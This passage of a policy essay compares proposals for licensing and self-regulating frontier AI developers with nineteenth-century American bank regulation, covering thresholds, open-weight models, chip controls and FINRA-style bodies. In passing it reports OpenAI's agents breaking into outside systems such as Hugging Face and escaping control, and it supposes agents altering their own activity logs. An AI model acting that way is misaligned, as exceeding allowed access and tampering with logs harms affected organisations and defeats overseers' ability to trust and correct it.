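Even in a system of hundreds of banks, the first Comptroller used his discretion to favor existing state banks over new ones, and high capital minimums kept some competitors out of small towns.

Critics see a similar advantage in the federal testing framework of August 2026. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their discussions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned President Trump that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench their models. Its signers included the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to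 Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement it made after a public records lawsuit.

This complaint is mainly about secrecy, which Congress could end by putting the conditions in a statute, as it did for banks. Some opponents of licensing would partly agree. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, a Cato Institute article, calls the voluntary framework "a licensing system in disguise." He dislikes formal approval like that required for drugs, because he expects officials to punish companies they disfavor. But he thinks the informal system may be worse, since under a formal one officials would at least give public reasons and companies could appeal. He wants Congress to set clear limits on what officials can do. His evidence from June 2026 therefore counts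 against unwritten licensing more than against a narrow licensing law.

### Whether a threshold would spare small companies

Supporters reply that a license would apply only to a few companies that can afford it. *The Once and Future Fable 5* states the underlying principle that a developer needs more regulation the closer its model is to the frontier.

If the testing and paperwork for a license cost $5 million a year, they would add 0.5% to the costs of a company spending $1 billion on AI research, but 50% to those of a company spending $10 million. The smaller company would pay nothing if the law covered only companies that spend more than $100 million.

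A threshold creates a new problem by discouraging companies just below it from growing. A company that spends $98 million and wants to spend another $5 million would also have to pay $5 million for a license, doubling the cost of the expansion. It might stay below the threshold instead, which would benefit the companies above it. Congress could reduce this effect by phasing in the requirements.

A threshold based on computing power would be easier to avoid. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a developer may use one model to write training data for another, and that training runs often fail and restart. If the law did not count the computing used for that data or for failed runs, a company could keep its official total below the limit. They prefer a threshold based on the company's total spending, which would include all this work.

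In a 2023 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open models, had cost less than $1 million to train. It used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours, which would cost $800,000 at the lowest rental price they found. Two years later, Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Very few small companies could train one with or without a license, so a well-placed licensing threshold would do less harm to competition than the 2023 essay suggested.

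But a small company doesn't have to train a frontier model from scratch. It can download a published one and train it further, for example to be better at hacking, at a fraction of the original cost. A threshold generous enough to protect small companies would probably exempt this company too.

### Models that nobody can recall

A developer cannot recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model or control how people use them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that a company running a closed model can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards and ban users. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses these options. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often easily undo that training.

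An American license might stop an American company from publishing dangerous weights, but many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report by Anthropic researchers, says that the Chinese company Z.ai released a model with strong hacking abilities and no meaningful safeguards against misuse. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But CAISI, the US government's testing office, found that the safeguards on an earlier version, GLM-5.2, also let it help develop exploits. Z.ai did not need permission from Washington to release either model. The federal framework reportedly doesn't cover open-source models in any case, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

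Wheeler compares unlicensed AI to pirate radio. While he was at the FCC, the agency shut down a station that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. FCC staff can find such stations by driving around with equipment that traces their signals. A person running a downloaded model at home sends out no signal to trace, so an AI license would be even harder to enforce.

The Economist's July 2026 article *America should not imprison frontier AI* considers whether America could ban Chinese open-weight models and punish foreigners who use them. It concludes that a permanent block would not work, because China's home market would keep the models' developers in business. It also considers a block undesirable, because many American companies and researchers rely on these cheap models. Open models can also help defend against cyberattacks. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face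 used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the breach by OpenAI's agents.

Strict American controls may also send customers abroad. Lawfare reports that after the export controls of June 2026, the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." The American defense contractor Palantir urged its customers to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate."

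Preventing Americans from publishing model weights could also raise a free speech problem. In the 1990s, the government tried to restrict encryption software with export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of secure online commerce, as Kapoor and Narayanan recall in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* finds that the First Amendment may give model algorithms or outputs some protection, but not enough to rule out regulation. It also identifies procedural due process as an obstacle, because the government would have to define clearly when a developer gains a legal interest in its model.

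### How far behind the open models are

If open-weight models were ten years behind closed ones, licensing the closed ones would keep dangerous abilities out of most people's hands for a decade. Researchers measure the lag by finding when the best closed model first reached the score that an open model has just achieved. Epoch AI has done this repeatedly, including in *Open-weight models*, and the most recent figure is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

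| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | Frontier scores | 93 days |

These figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened until October and then shrank. The lag in hacking matters most for the dangers that officials worried about in 2026. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's hacking index in October, just below two closed models from April, which scored 162 and 165 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). By October the best closed models had reached 171.

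The true lag may be somewhat longer than most of these estimates. *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers of open models may be preparing for the public tests, deliberately or otherwise. Still, the lag is less than a year on all of these measures.

Raschka's comparison also shows the limits of an American licensing law. The leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier, while Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If officials had refused to let Amazon publish Ergo's weights, people could still have downloaded the better Chinese model.

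### What a few months are worth

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2023 that licensing would gain a few years at most. In their 2026 essay, they argue that restrictions can gain only a few months, and that the government should focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They want it to help schools, hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their own systems, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These defenses would work regardless of which country's model an attacker used.

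Supporters of licensing can answer that a few months are valuable if defenders use them well. Fasano and colleagues report that when Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, those partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

But finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. Researchers at Epoch AI gave the model GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked backward from the fixes to build successful attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. A six-month head start helps a company that updates its software in a week much more than a hospital that takes a year.

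The Economist adds that long delays could be dangerous. If regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power, and everyone else would have to cope with a sudden jump in capability when the models were finally released. This is a good argument for short, staged delays, but a license can include those.

A better reply for supporters is that open-weight models don't affect every danger licensing is meant to reduce. OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems while the company was still training and testing them. If a Chinese laboratory had published a similar model six months later, those tests would have been no safer. The open-weights objection is therefore strong against a license meant to keep capabilities scarce, but much weaker against one meant to prevent accidents inside the leading companies.

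### What could do the work of the 10% tax

The 10% tax on state bank notes worked because the notes had to keep passing through banks, which officials could identify, and because the tax far exceeded what a bank could earn by paying out a note.

A 10% tax on the use of unlicensed models would have neither advantage. AISI found that one long hacking exercise cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. The tax would raise the cost of using GLM-5.2 to about $51. Removing the saving would require a tax of about 85%, and an attacker running the model on his own computers would not report what he owed.

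Chips are a more promising point of control, because training a frontier model requires many specialized ones. Officials could let only licensed developers buy or use them in large numbers. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, and according to The Economist, a shortage may slow Chinese laboratories by months, or a year at most. A laboratory denied chips can look for smugglers or rent computers in a third country. It can also reduce the computing it needs through distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a better one.

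The industry disagrees about whether to close that last route. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter from technology companies, argues that open models spread the benefits of AI and give Americans more control over it. Nvidia sells the chips these models run on, so it gains from their spread. Willison, who blogs about AI, was surprised that the letter also defended distillation as a widely used technique, and noted that Anthropic had not signed the letter.

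Cloud companies, which rent out computers in data centers, could refuse large training jobs to unlicensed customers. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss a version in which data centers report customers who use more than a set amount of computing. A developer could avoid this by dividing the work among several providers, using a foreign data center or building its own. They also expect the surveillance to become more intrusive as training gets cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image recognition system to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $2.3 million in seven years, and officials would have to watch far more customers to catch everyone who could train it.

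A reader's comment on an essay at AI as Normal Technology replies that governments already monitor financial transactions of $10,000. This is a fair point about training, since few people regard the reporting of such payments by banks as an extraordinary power. Monitoring payments would do less to control the use of finished models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier models from a year or less earlier, so a person might not need a cloud company or a data center to run a capable model.

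**Government procurement** would copy another part of the 1860s system, in which the Treasury accepted national bank notes for most taxes. Federal agencies could refuse to buy AI from unlicensed developers and require their contractors to do the same. A developer with mostly private customers could give up federal business and stay unlicensed. A contractor could also use an unlicensed model without disclosing it, perhaps inside another company's software. The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, but the company still released a frontier model, Fable 5, afterward. Londoño warns that officials can use such designations to retaliate against companies.

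Control over chips and large cloud contracts could make a license very hard to avoid for an American company training frontier models. Even combined with procurement rules, that control would have little effect on a person running a published model. Congress could drive state bank notes out of use because they were worthless unless other people accepted them, but a downloaded model works even if everyone else refuses to use it.

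### The demand for a ban

Other critics think a license would allow too much. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

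Licensing assumes that developing frontier AI would be acceptable under some set of conditions. If nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, no developer can honestly meet those conditions, and an official license would only reassure investors and the public. Licensing could also give the government a reason to keep the industry going. National bank charters gave it such a reason to some extent, by putting a federal guarantee behind private banks' notes and making those banks regular buyers of federal debt.

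Supporters of licensing can reply that officials could refuse every application until a developer showed that its system was safe. A ban would also require much of the same oversight as licensing, because someone would have to test models for the forbidden traits and inspect the companies. Reason argues that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists, which shows how much would depend on the definitions. A purely American ban would leave foreign models available, much as states that prohibited banks still had to deal with notes from banks in neighboring states.

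Licensing and a ban differ most when the evidence is uncertain. An examiner who refuses a license must resist pressure from a company that may have spent billions of dollars. Under a ban, the company would have to persuade Congress to change the law. A ban is therefore harder to weaken, but also harder to correct if it covers harmless systems. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Officials could enforce it only by examining how companies use their models internally, before they release anything.

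## Who should regulate: private bodies, states or the federal government

People who want oversight of AI developers disagree about who should provide it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wants a federal agency that has the power to block a model's release from the day the agency opens. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants an industry-funded organization under government oversight. California and New York have passed their own laws, and some conservatives would let states compete to charter developers. Bankers and legislators tried versions of most of these arrangements in the nineteenth century.

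### Banks that policed one another

From the 1820s, the Suffolk Bank in Boston cleared notes for banks across New England and kept those notes at face value. Each member bank kept a deposit with the Suffolk, which accepted every member's notes at face value and settled the differences. If a Vermont bank sent in $5,000 of a Maine bank's notes on the day the Maine bank sent in $4,000 of the Vermont bank's, the Suffolk would move $1,000 from the Maine bank's deposit to the Vermont bank's, and nobody would have to carry coin between the two states.

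Joining was voluntary, but the Suffolk could collect an outsider's notes and present them in bulk for coin. It also had reason to watch its members, because it was in effect lending to any member whose returning notes exceeded that member's deposit. The Carolina Journal opinion article *Command or Competition* calls the Suffolk a "de facto supervisor" and argues that such a system was possible only where states regulated banks fairly lightly. But the Suffolk did not guarantee anyone's notes or prevent panics. *An Antebellum Lesson* (Clement 2010) reports that banks throughout New England stopped paying coin in May 1837, a day after New York's banks did.

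New York tried to protect people when a bank failed. Joshua Forman, a Syracuse businessman, took the idea from the Hong merchants of Canton, who held special charters to trade with foreigners and were liable for one another's debts. He argued that banks with the exclusive right to issue a state's paper money should share responsibility for it (quoted in FDIC 2024).

Under New York's Safety Fund law of 1829, each bank that got a new or renewed charter paid 0.5% of its capital into a state fund every year until it had paid 3%. A bank with $200,000 of capital paid $1,000 a year for six years. At its peak, the fund had about 90 member banks. If each had been that size and paid in full, the fund would have held only $540,000.

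When four banks failed in 1841, their creditors claimed more than $1.7 million from the insurance fund, which held only $572,000. Three more failed the next year. The state sold nearly $1 million of bonds to cover the gap, and the creditors had all their money by the end of 1847. Noteholders who couldn't wait commonly sold their notes for 30 to 50% less than face value. In 1842 the legislature stopped insuring deposits and covered only notes.

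Vermont and Michigan copied the fund with worse results. Vermont let banks leave, and its treasurer mistakenly refunded their contributions. Golembe and Warburton (1958), in *Insurance of Bank Obligations in Six States*, find that Vermont's fund could otherwise have paid every claim that creditors of its two failed banks presented. Michigan extended its insurance to free banks, so it nominally covered the wildcat banks of 1837. But the state's banks had paid in only about $3,000, all spent on administration, and the failures would have cost the fund about $1.2 million.

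### Why Indiana's banks did not fail

In 1834, Indiana set up its State Bank as a federation of independent banks, 10 at first and later 13, each with its own shareholders and profits. The banks guaranteed one another's debts instead of paying into a fund. If a failed bank's assets and shareholders could not cover what it owed within a year, the other banks had to pay the rest.

A central board supervised the banks. The legislature appointed its president and four directors, and each bank supplied one more, so bankers held the majority. By a two-thirds vote, the board could close a bank for mismanagement as well as insolvency, and the bank could not appeal to a court. The board could also limit dividends and lending.

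Hugh McCulloch, who worked at one of these banks long before he became Comptroller, recalled that examiners never announced their visits. In March 1840 the president sent an examiner to three northern banks with a list of 21 questions. One was whether any director had borrowed in someone else's name to hide how much he owed.

In 1838 the board threatened to suspend the Lafayette bank, whose cashier and directors had been lending heavily to themselves, and the cashier resigned. In 1843 it closed the Lawrenceburgh bank for favoring its own shareholders and directors with loans. Receivers put the bank's affairs in order, and it reopened in February 1844 without the other banks having to pay anything.

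Ohio and Iowa later combined a mutual guarantee with a fund. The results in the six states were very different:

| State and years | What the banks promised | Results |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 1829–66 | Limited yearly payments into a fund | Ten banks made claims after the 1837 crisis; creditors got full payment, some after years |
| Vermont, 1831–66 | Limited yearly payments into a fund | Two failures; creditors of one waited 12 years, and creditors of the other got less than half their claims |
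| Michigan, 1836–42 | Limited yearly payments into a fund | The fund collapsed and protected nobody |
| Indiana, 1834–65 | To cover one another's notes and deposits | No failures |
| Ohio, 1845–66 | To cover one another's notes | Four failures; the other banks redeemed all the notes |
| Iowa, 1858–65 | To cover one another's notes | No failures, in fairly good economic times |

Weber (2011) argues in *Bank Liability Insurance Schemes Before 1865* that the insurance schemes worked when banks had both a strong reason to restrain one another and the power to do it. New York's commissioners could not own bank shares, and they could act against a bank only if it was insolvent or had broken the law. New York's scheme also limited each bank's yearly payments, however badly another bank behaved.

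Ohio's banks had the power but less reason to use it. Weber estimates that an average bank's failure would have cost each surviving bank about 20% of its capital in Indiana but only about 5% in Ohio. Indiana's figure was higher partly because only 12 surviving banks split the loss, compared with more than 30 in Ohio, and partly because Indiana's banks also had to cover deposits.

This explanation is plausible, but it depends heavily on one state, Indiana, which allowed no other banks until 1852. A bank protected from local competition has less reason to gamble. Still, protection can't be the whole explanation, because the federation also survived the panics of 1854 and 1857, when it had competitors. Between 1854 and 1863, 68 of Indiana's free banks suspended operations.

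But critics complained that the board's caution kept the state short of currency, and the federation could not get its charter renewed when it expired in 1857. The arrangement continued only because the legislature had narrowly agreed to charter a similar successor.

### A brokerage regulator as a model for AI

Several recent proposals would also have the AI industry police itself, but under federal oversight. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Every firm must belong to FINRA, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, reviews FINRA's rules and can change them.

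In April 2026, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposed a self-regulatory organization of this kind for frontier developers. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adopted the idea in June, and in July Hassabis published his own version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Thomas then added detail to his proposal and revised parts of it in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). For example, he had first wanted to give every developer a seat on the board but now prefers elections, which would make it harder for one company to push rules that favor it.

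| | Hassabis | Google | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Developers whose models pass set capability benchmarks | Developers of a frontier model, perhaps defined at first by 10^26 training operations | American developers above 10^26 operations, until a capability test replaces the threshold |
| Board | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Independent directors and industry representatives | Independent majority of two or three seats |
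| Rules | The organization writes tests and works with federal agencies on national security | The organization sets standards, and an agency oversees it | A federal supervisor approves every rule |
| Enforcement | Voluntary review up to 30 days before release, later a test that models must pass | Yearly audits by outside firms, with confidential reports | The organization's own examiners, fines and suspensions |
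| Funding | Mostly industry | Industry | A charge on companies that supply computing power |

The Trump administration has considered a similar plan. In July, Claims Journal (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The president had not yet reviewed the proposal, and it was unclear who would pay for the regulator or what tests it would run. Hassabis hoped to have an organization working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

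Thomas doubts that the SEC is the right supervisor, because it lacks the expertise and security clearances to test whether models can help with hacking or biological weapons. He would turn part of CAISI, the federal AI testing office, into a new supervisor within the Commerce Department.

Suppose that, under Thomas's design, the supervisor learns that some developers' AI agents can alter their own activity logs. It orders the organization to propose a rule by a set date. The organization's technical staff draft a rule requiring tamper-proof logs, the board approves it, and the supervisor accepts it after public comment. If the organization had ignored the order or proposed an inadequate rule, the supervisor could have written one itself. Thomas expects that threat to keep the companies working on rules, since they would rather write them themselves.

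An examiner later finds that one developer's logs fail the test. The two sides first try to agree on a fix. If they cannot, the case goes to a formal hearing, and the developer can appeal to the board, then the supervisor, and finally a federal court. The supervisor can also act against the developer directly if the organization does nothing.

Thomas argues for a private organization mainly on practical grounds. He estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, which Congress will not pay civil servants. Hiring a hundred such engineers would cost $100 million a year, which the organization could raise with a 0.1% charge on $100 billion of computing. A private organization can also change its rules faster. FINRA's minor rule changes, for example, take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them.

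### What AI rivals have at stake in one another's safety

If one of Indiana's banks had failed, its neighbors could have lost a fifth of their capital. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no rival developer had to pay for the damage. A rival might even gain from an accident if customers switched to its models.

Developers do share some risks, since a catastrophe at one company would probably bring stricter rules for all of them. In June 2026, while Anthropic was still under export controls, officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of its own model. But such restrictions are uncertain, and they may come only after the harm is done.

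Thomas argues that rivals have a different motive, because each rule costs some companies more than others, so at least one member will always want the organization to enforce it. This would probably produce many complaints about rivals. However, a company that wants to burden its competitors will favor the rules that cost those competitors most, which may not be the rules that prevent the most harm. Indiana's banks had less reason to burden one another, since each was in a different town and would have won few customers by getting another closed.

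Thomas has a better argument, which doesn't require rivals to share losses. A company that delays a release for more testing loses customers to one that doesn't. He points out that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee because it saw little sense in unilateral commitments when competitors were "blazing ahead." If every developer had to do the same tests, a careful company would no longer lose business by doing them. The Suffolk was somewhat similar, since a bank could accept other members' notes at par knowing they would accept its own.

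Congress could also give developers a direct stake in one another's safety by having them guarantee one another's damages. If one of five developers caused $10 billion of damage but could pay only $2 billion, the other four would owe $2 billion each. Each developer would therefore want to know in advance how the others test their models. Thomas describes a milder proposal, in which companies join private groups in return for protection from lawsuits. If one member failed, its whole group could lose that protection.

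Such a guarantee would be hard to adapt to AI. Indiana's banks were useful supervisors because they could see one another's books and close a bank, while AI developers have valuable secrets and compete for the same customers. Giving them the power to stop one another's releases would invite abuse. The damage from a large catastrophe could also exceed what all the developers together could pay. An organization with an independent board would avoid the worst of these problems, but its examiners, like New York's commissioners, would have none of their own money at risk.

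### Who pays the examiners

FINRA's record gives critics another reason to doubt private regulation. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that a former FINRA head of enforcement thinks some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay its fines than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted," but a consulting firm found that it labeled none in the first year, even though at least 13 seemed to qualify.

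Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding to the credit ratings that bond issuers bought before the 2008 financial crisis. They would let companies pay only for shared testing equipment, not for defining what counts as safe. Outside institutions would do the testing, and developers would have to commit money and access to their models together, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

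Thomas's charge on computing power partly addresses this objection, since no developer could threaten to stop paying. It does less to address the problem of people who hope to work for a developer later. His independent majority would help more with that if its members stayed independent, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that even public representatives can develop conflicts of interest over time.

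Hassabis wants the system to start as voluntary, which is a further weakness. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Kahn, accepts the practical case for this but wants a clear plan for making the system mandatory. Vermont's bank insurance suffered because banks could leave, whereas Indiana's guarantee bound all its banks from the day they opened.

### Whether a private body can hold public power

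Kevin Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, argues that self-regulation tends to turn into federal regulation. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, a later SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. In 1975, after the exchanges had fallen short, Congress gave the SEC more power to review, change and add to their rules. Frazier concedes that some of this change was justified, but he expects a self-regulatory organization for AI to come under federal control in the same way.

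Frazier also sees a constitutional problem, because Congress generally cannot give a private group coercive power unless public officials keep final authority. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case, because expulsion could put a brokerage out of business. Blocking a frontier model could similarly cost its developer billions of dollars. Frazier argues that if officials have to review every important decision, the organization will lose the speed that was its main attraction.

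Supporters can point out that FINRA survived. It changed its procedures, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*. The same article proposes that any mandatory organization for AI expire after five years unless Congress renews it. The supervisor Thomas proposes would approve all the rules and hear appeals, which should answer much of the constitutional objection. Review would slow the decision to block a model, but officials could let routine changes to tests take effect immediately.

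Even if an AI organization came under tighter federal control after forty years, the country would have had a working regulator in the meantime, so the historical objection is less damaging than it looks.

Frazier would divide the work among several private bodies. A cybersecurity body would answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and a body for biological risks would answer to the health department. CAISI would set common minimum standards, and a federal agency would either make any decision to block a model or review it before it took effect. Each body would then have a supervisor that knows the subject. But a single model can be good at both hacking and biology, so its developer would face several sets of examiners. No existing agency is an obvious choice to oversee the risk of an AI escaping its developer's control, as OpenAI's agents did.

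Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because it exercises federal power through people whom neither the president nor any department head appointed. His employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made this argument in a pending case.

More supervision would not easily satisfy Morgan, because he objects to the feature Thomas values most, the board's independence from the president. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets a president remove the heads of independent agencies at will, and Thomas wants a private board partly because no president could remove its members. A safer design would let the private body write tests and recommend action but leave binding orders to federal officials, although those orders would then be more exposed to politics.

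### One federal rule or a federal minimum

Congress can preempt state AI laws with one national rule, or it can set a minimum and let states go further. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within ten days. Either option would shorten California's usual deadline of 15 days. A single national rule would also lengthen New York's 72-hour deadline, while a minimum would leave it in place.

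The case for a single national rule is that a developer usually sells the same model in every state, so one strict state can set policy for the whole country, including people who can't vote there. Google adds that only the federal government has the intelligence needed to judge threats to national security. Different reporting deadlines are a weak example of the burden of differing state laws, since a company that reports within 72 hours satisfies both states. Conflicting laws would be a much bigger problem, for example if one state required a company to publish test results that another required it to keep secret.

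States can also find out what works before Congress acts. Congress based the national banking system largely on New York's free banking law, whose flaws New York had spent years correcting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state AI bills failed, while more modest ones that resemble companies' existing practices became law. OpenAI wants Congress to write several of these state laws into federal law, an approach the Institute for Security and Technology calls "reverse federalism." That would make the rules uniform, but if Congress also barred stricter state laws, it would end the states' experiments while the rules were still fairly undemanding.

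Preempting state AI laws may require a political compromise. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to discourage states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted overwhelmingly to drop the measure. Thomas thinks supporters of preemption will need votes from people who want binding safety rules, so both sides could get what they want from the same law.

The order in which Congress acts also matters. Congress offered banks a national charter and national notes two years before it passed the 10% tax on state notes. If it overrode state AI laws before a working federal system was in place, developers could be left with almost no rules. A federal minimum is safer until officials have shown that they can enforce something stronger.

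### Letting developers choose their regulator

*A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* (Hodges and Cochrane, 2025), a Heritage Foundation article, proposes that the states and the federal government offer competing AI charters. A developer that met a charter's conditions on matters such as transparency and child safety would get some protection from lawsuits. If xAI chose a Texas charter for its Grok model, California could not impose stricter rules on the subjects the charter covered. A company could also decline every charter and follow each state's laws.

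Since 1863, banks in the United States have been able to choose between a state and a federal charter. *Money and Federalism* (Awrey 2025) notes that no other country gives both levels of government such overlapping power over banks. Critics fear that letting companies choose their regulator leads each government to lower its standards to attract them.

The history only partly supports them. In New York, banks covered by the Safety Fund fell from about 91% of all banks in 1837 to 2% in 1865, because free banks did not have to join. But the free banks became fairly safe once the state tightened its rules on bonds, so the shift to free banking did not simply lower standards. In Indiana, about 90 free banks were operating within two years of the 1852 law, and many soon failed. The older federation did not relax its supervision to compete with the free banks, but weaker rules still spread because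 new bankers could choose them.

Congress lowered the minimum capital for national banks in 1900, after many founders had avoided it by taking state charters, though the lower minimum helped small towns get banks. Awrey thinks the divided system of state and federal charters eventually produced strong federal oversight and protection for depositors. But he warns that newer payment companies operate mostly under state licenses, outside that protection.

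Competition between charters is most dangerous when someone other than the customer bears the loss. Hodges and Cochrane compare their plan to corporate law, under which a company can incorporate in Delaware and do business elsewhere. But Delaware's law mainly governs relations between a company's managers and its shareholders, who can refuse to buy the shares. A hospital in Ohio hit by a cyberattack that used AI had no say in which charter the AI's developer chose. Texas might gain jobs and tax revenue by offering an easy charter. Texans are about 9% of the US population, so if an attack did $1 billion of damage spread evenly across the country, they would bear only about $90 million.

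Hodges and Cochrane would add minimum federal protections to prevent a race to the bottom. For their plan to be safe, those protections would have to cover hacking, biological weapons and loss of control over AI agents. States could then compete on issues that mostly affect a model's own users, such as how a company handles their data.

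## Whether reserves and redemption could limit the harm from AI

The National Bank Acts included financial rules that determined who paid when a bank could not redeem its notes, but licensing AI developers would not determine who pays when one of them causes harm.

These rules have possible counterparts for a frontier developer:

| Rule for national banks | Counterpart for an AI developer |
|---|---|
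| Bond deposit at the Treasury | An assurance bond, which the developer forfeits if it causes harm or breaks its license conditions |
| Reserve of lawful money | Minimum capital or compulsory insurance |
| Double liability of shareholders | Strict liability for the developer, or liability that extends to its investors |
| Treasury guarantee of notes | Public money for losses above a set amount |
| Redemption on demand | Recalling a model, returning to an earlier version or shutting it down |

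### Why the rules suited banknotes

A person holding a $10 note could lose at most $10. If a bank had $90,000 of notes outstanding, its noteholders could lose at most $90,000 in total, so an official knew in advance how much security to demand. A noteholder did not have to prove that the banker had been careless, because the note was a promise to pay. A payment of $10 from the Treasury fully made up for the loss on a $10 note.

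Insurers look for similar features. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) uses six tests of whether a risk is insurable, condensed from a 1982 list. They include whether losses happen at random, whether anyone can estimate their likelihood and size, and whether the largest possible loss has a limit. Losses on banknotes clearly met the last test. They met the randomness test less well, because a fall in bond prices could close many banks at once, but the Treasury was large enough to pay all the noteholders.

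### The same rules for stablecoins

Congress has recently applied much of this package to stablecoins. The *GENIUS Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) allows only approved issuers to issue payment stablecoins in the United States. Anyone who knowingly breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to five years in prison, or both. Congress used a tax to drive out state bank notes in 1865, but it banned unapproved stablecoin issuers directly.

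| | National bank notes under the 1864 Act | Stablecoins under the GENIUS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Backing | Federal bonds, with notes limited to 90% of their value | At least $1 of cash, bank deposits, short-term Treasury debt or similar assets for each $1 issued |
| Redemption | In lawful money, at the bank or its agent | At a fixed value, under a published policy |
| Reports | Monthly to the Comptroller, quarterly in a newspaper | Monthly online, examined by an accounting firm and certified by executives |
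| If the issuer fails | The Treasury pays noteholders in full | Holders come first in bankruptcy but have no federal insurance |

The new law reduces the old mismatch between notes payable on demand and long-term bonds. Treasury debt in a stablecoin's reserve generally must mature within 93 days. If interest rates rose from 5% to 6%, a 20-year bond would lose about 11% of its value, more than the 10% margin that protected national bank notes. A three-month bill would lose about a quarter of 1%.

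A stablecoin issuer must also stay out of most other business, whereas a national bank could lend its depositors' money. Very large issuers come under federal supervision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026), nonbank issuers can choose state regulation while they have less than $10 billion of coins outstanding, if the state's rules are similar enough to the federal ones.

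People disagree about whether stablecoins will repeat the problems of private banknotes. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, objects that stablecoins carry their issuer's name and often trade at varying prices, as private notes did in the 1850s. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *What Does U.S. Free Banking Tell Us About Stablecoins?* (2025) replies that holders can redeem stablecoins almost instantly from anywhere, and gives prices of $0.9998 and $0.9999 for the two best known. On a $10,000 payment, those discounts come to $1 or $2, compared with $225 for most Illinois notes in June 1860.

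That comparison is fair only when markets are calm, as the collapse of Illinois notes in 1861 showed. The institute also expects full audits to reassure holders, but according to the Congressional Research Service, only issuers with more than $50 billion of coins outstanding have to submit audited annual accounts.

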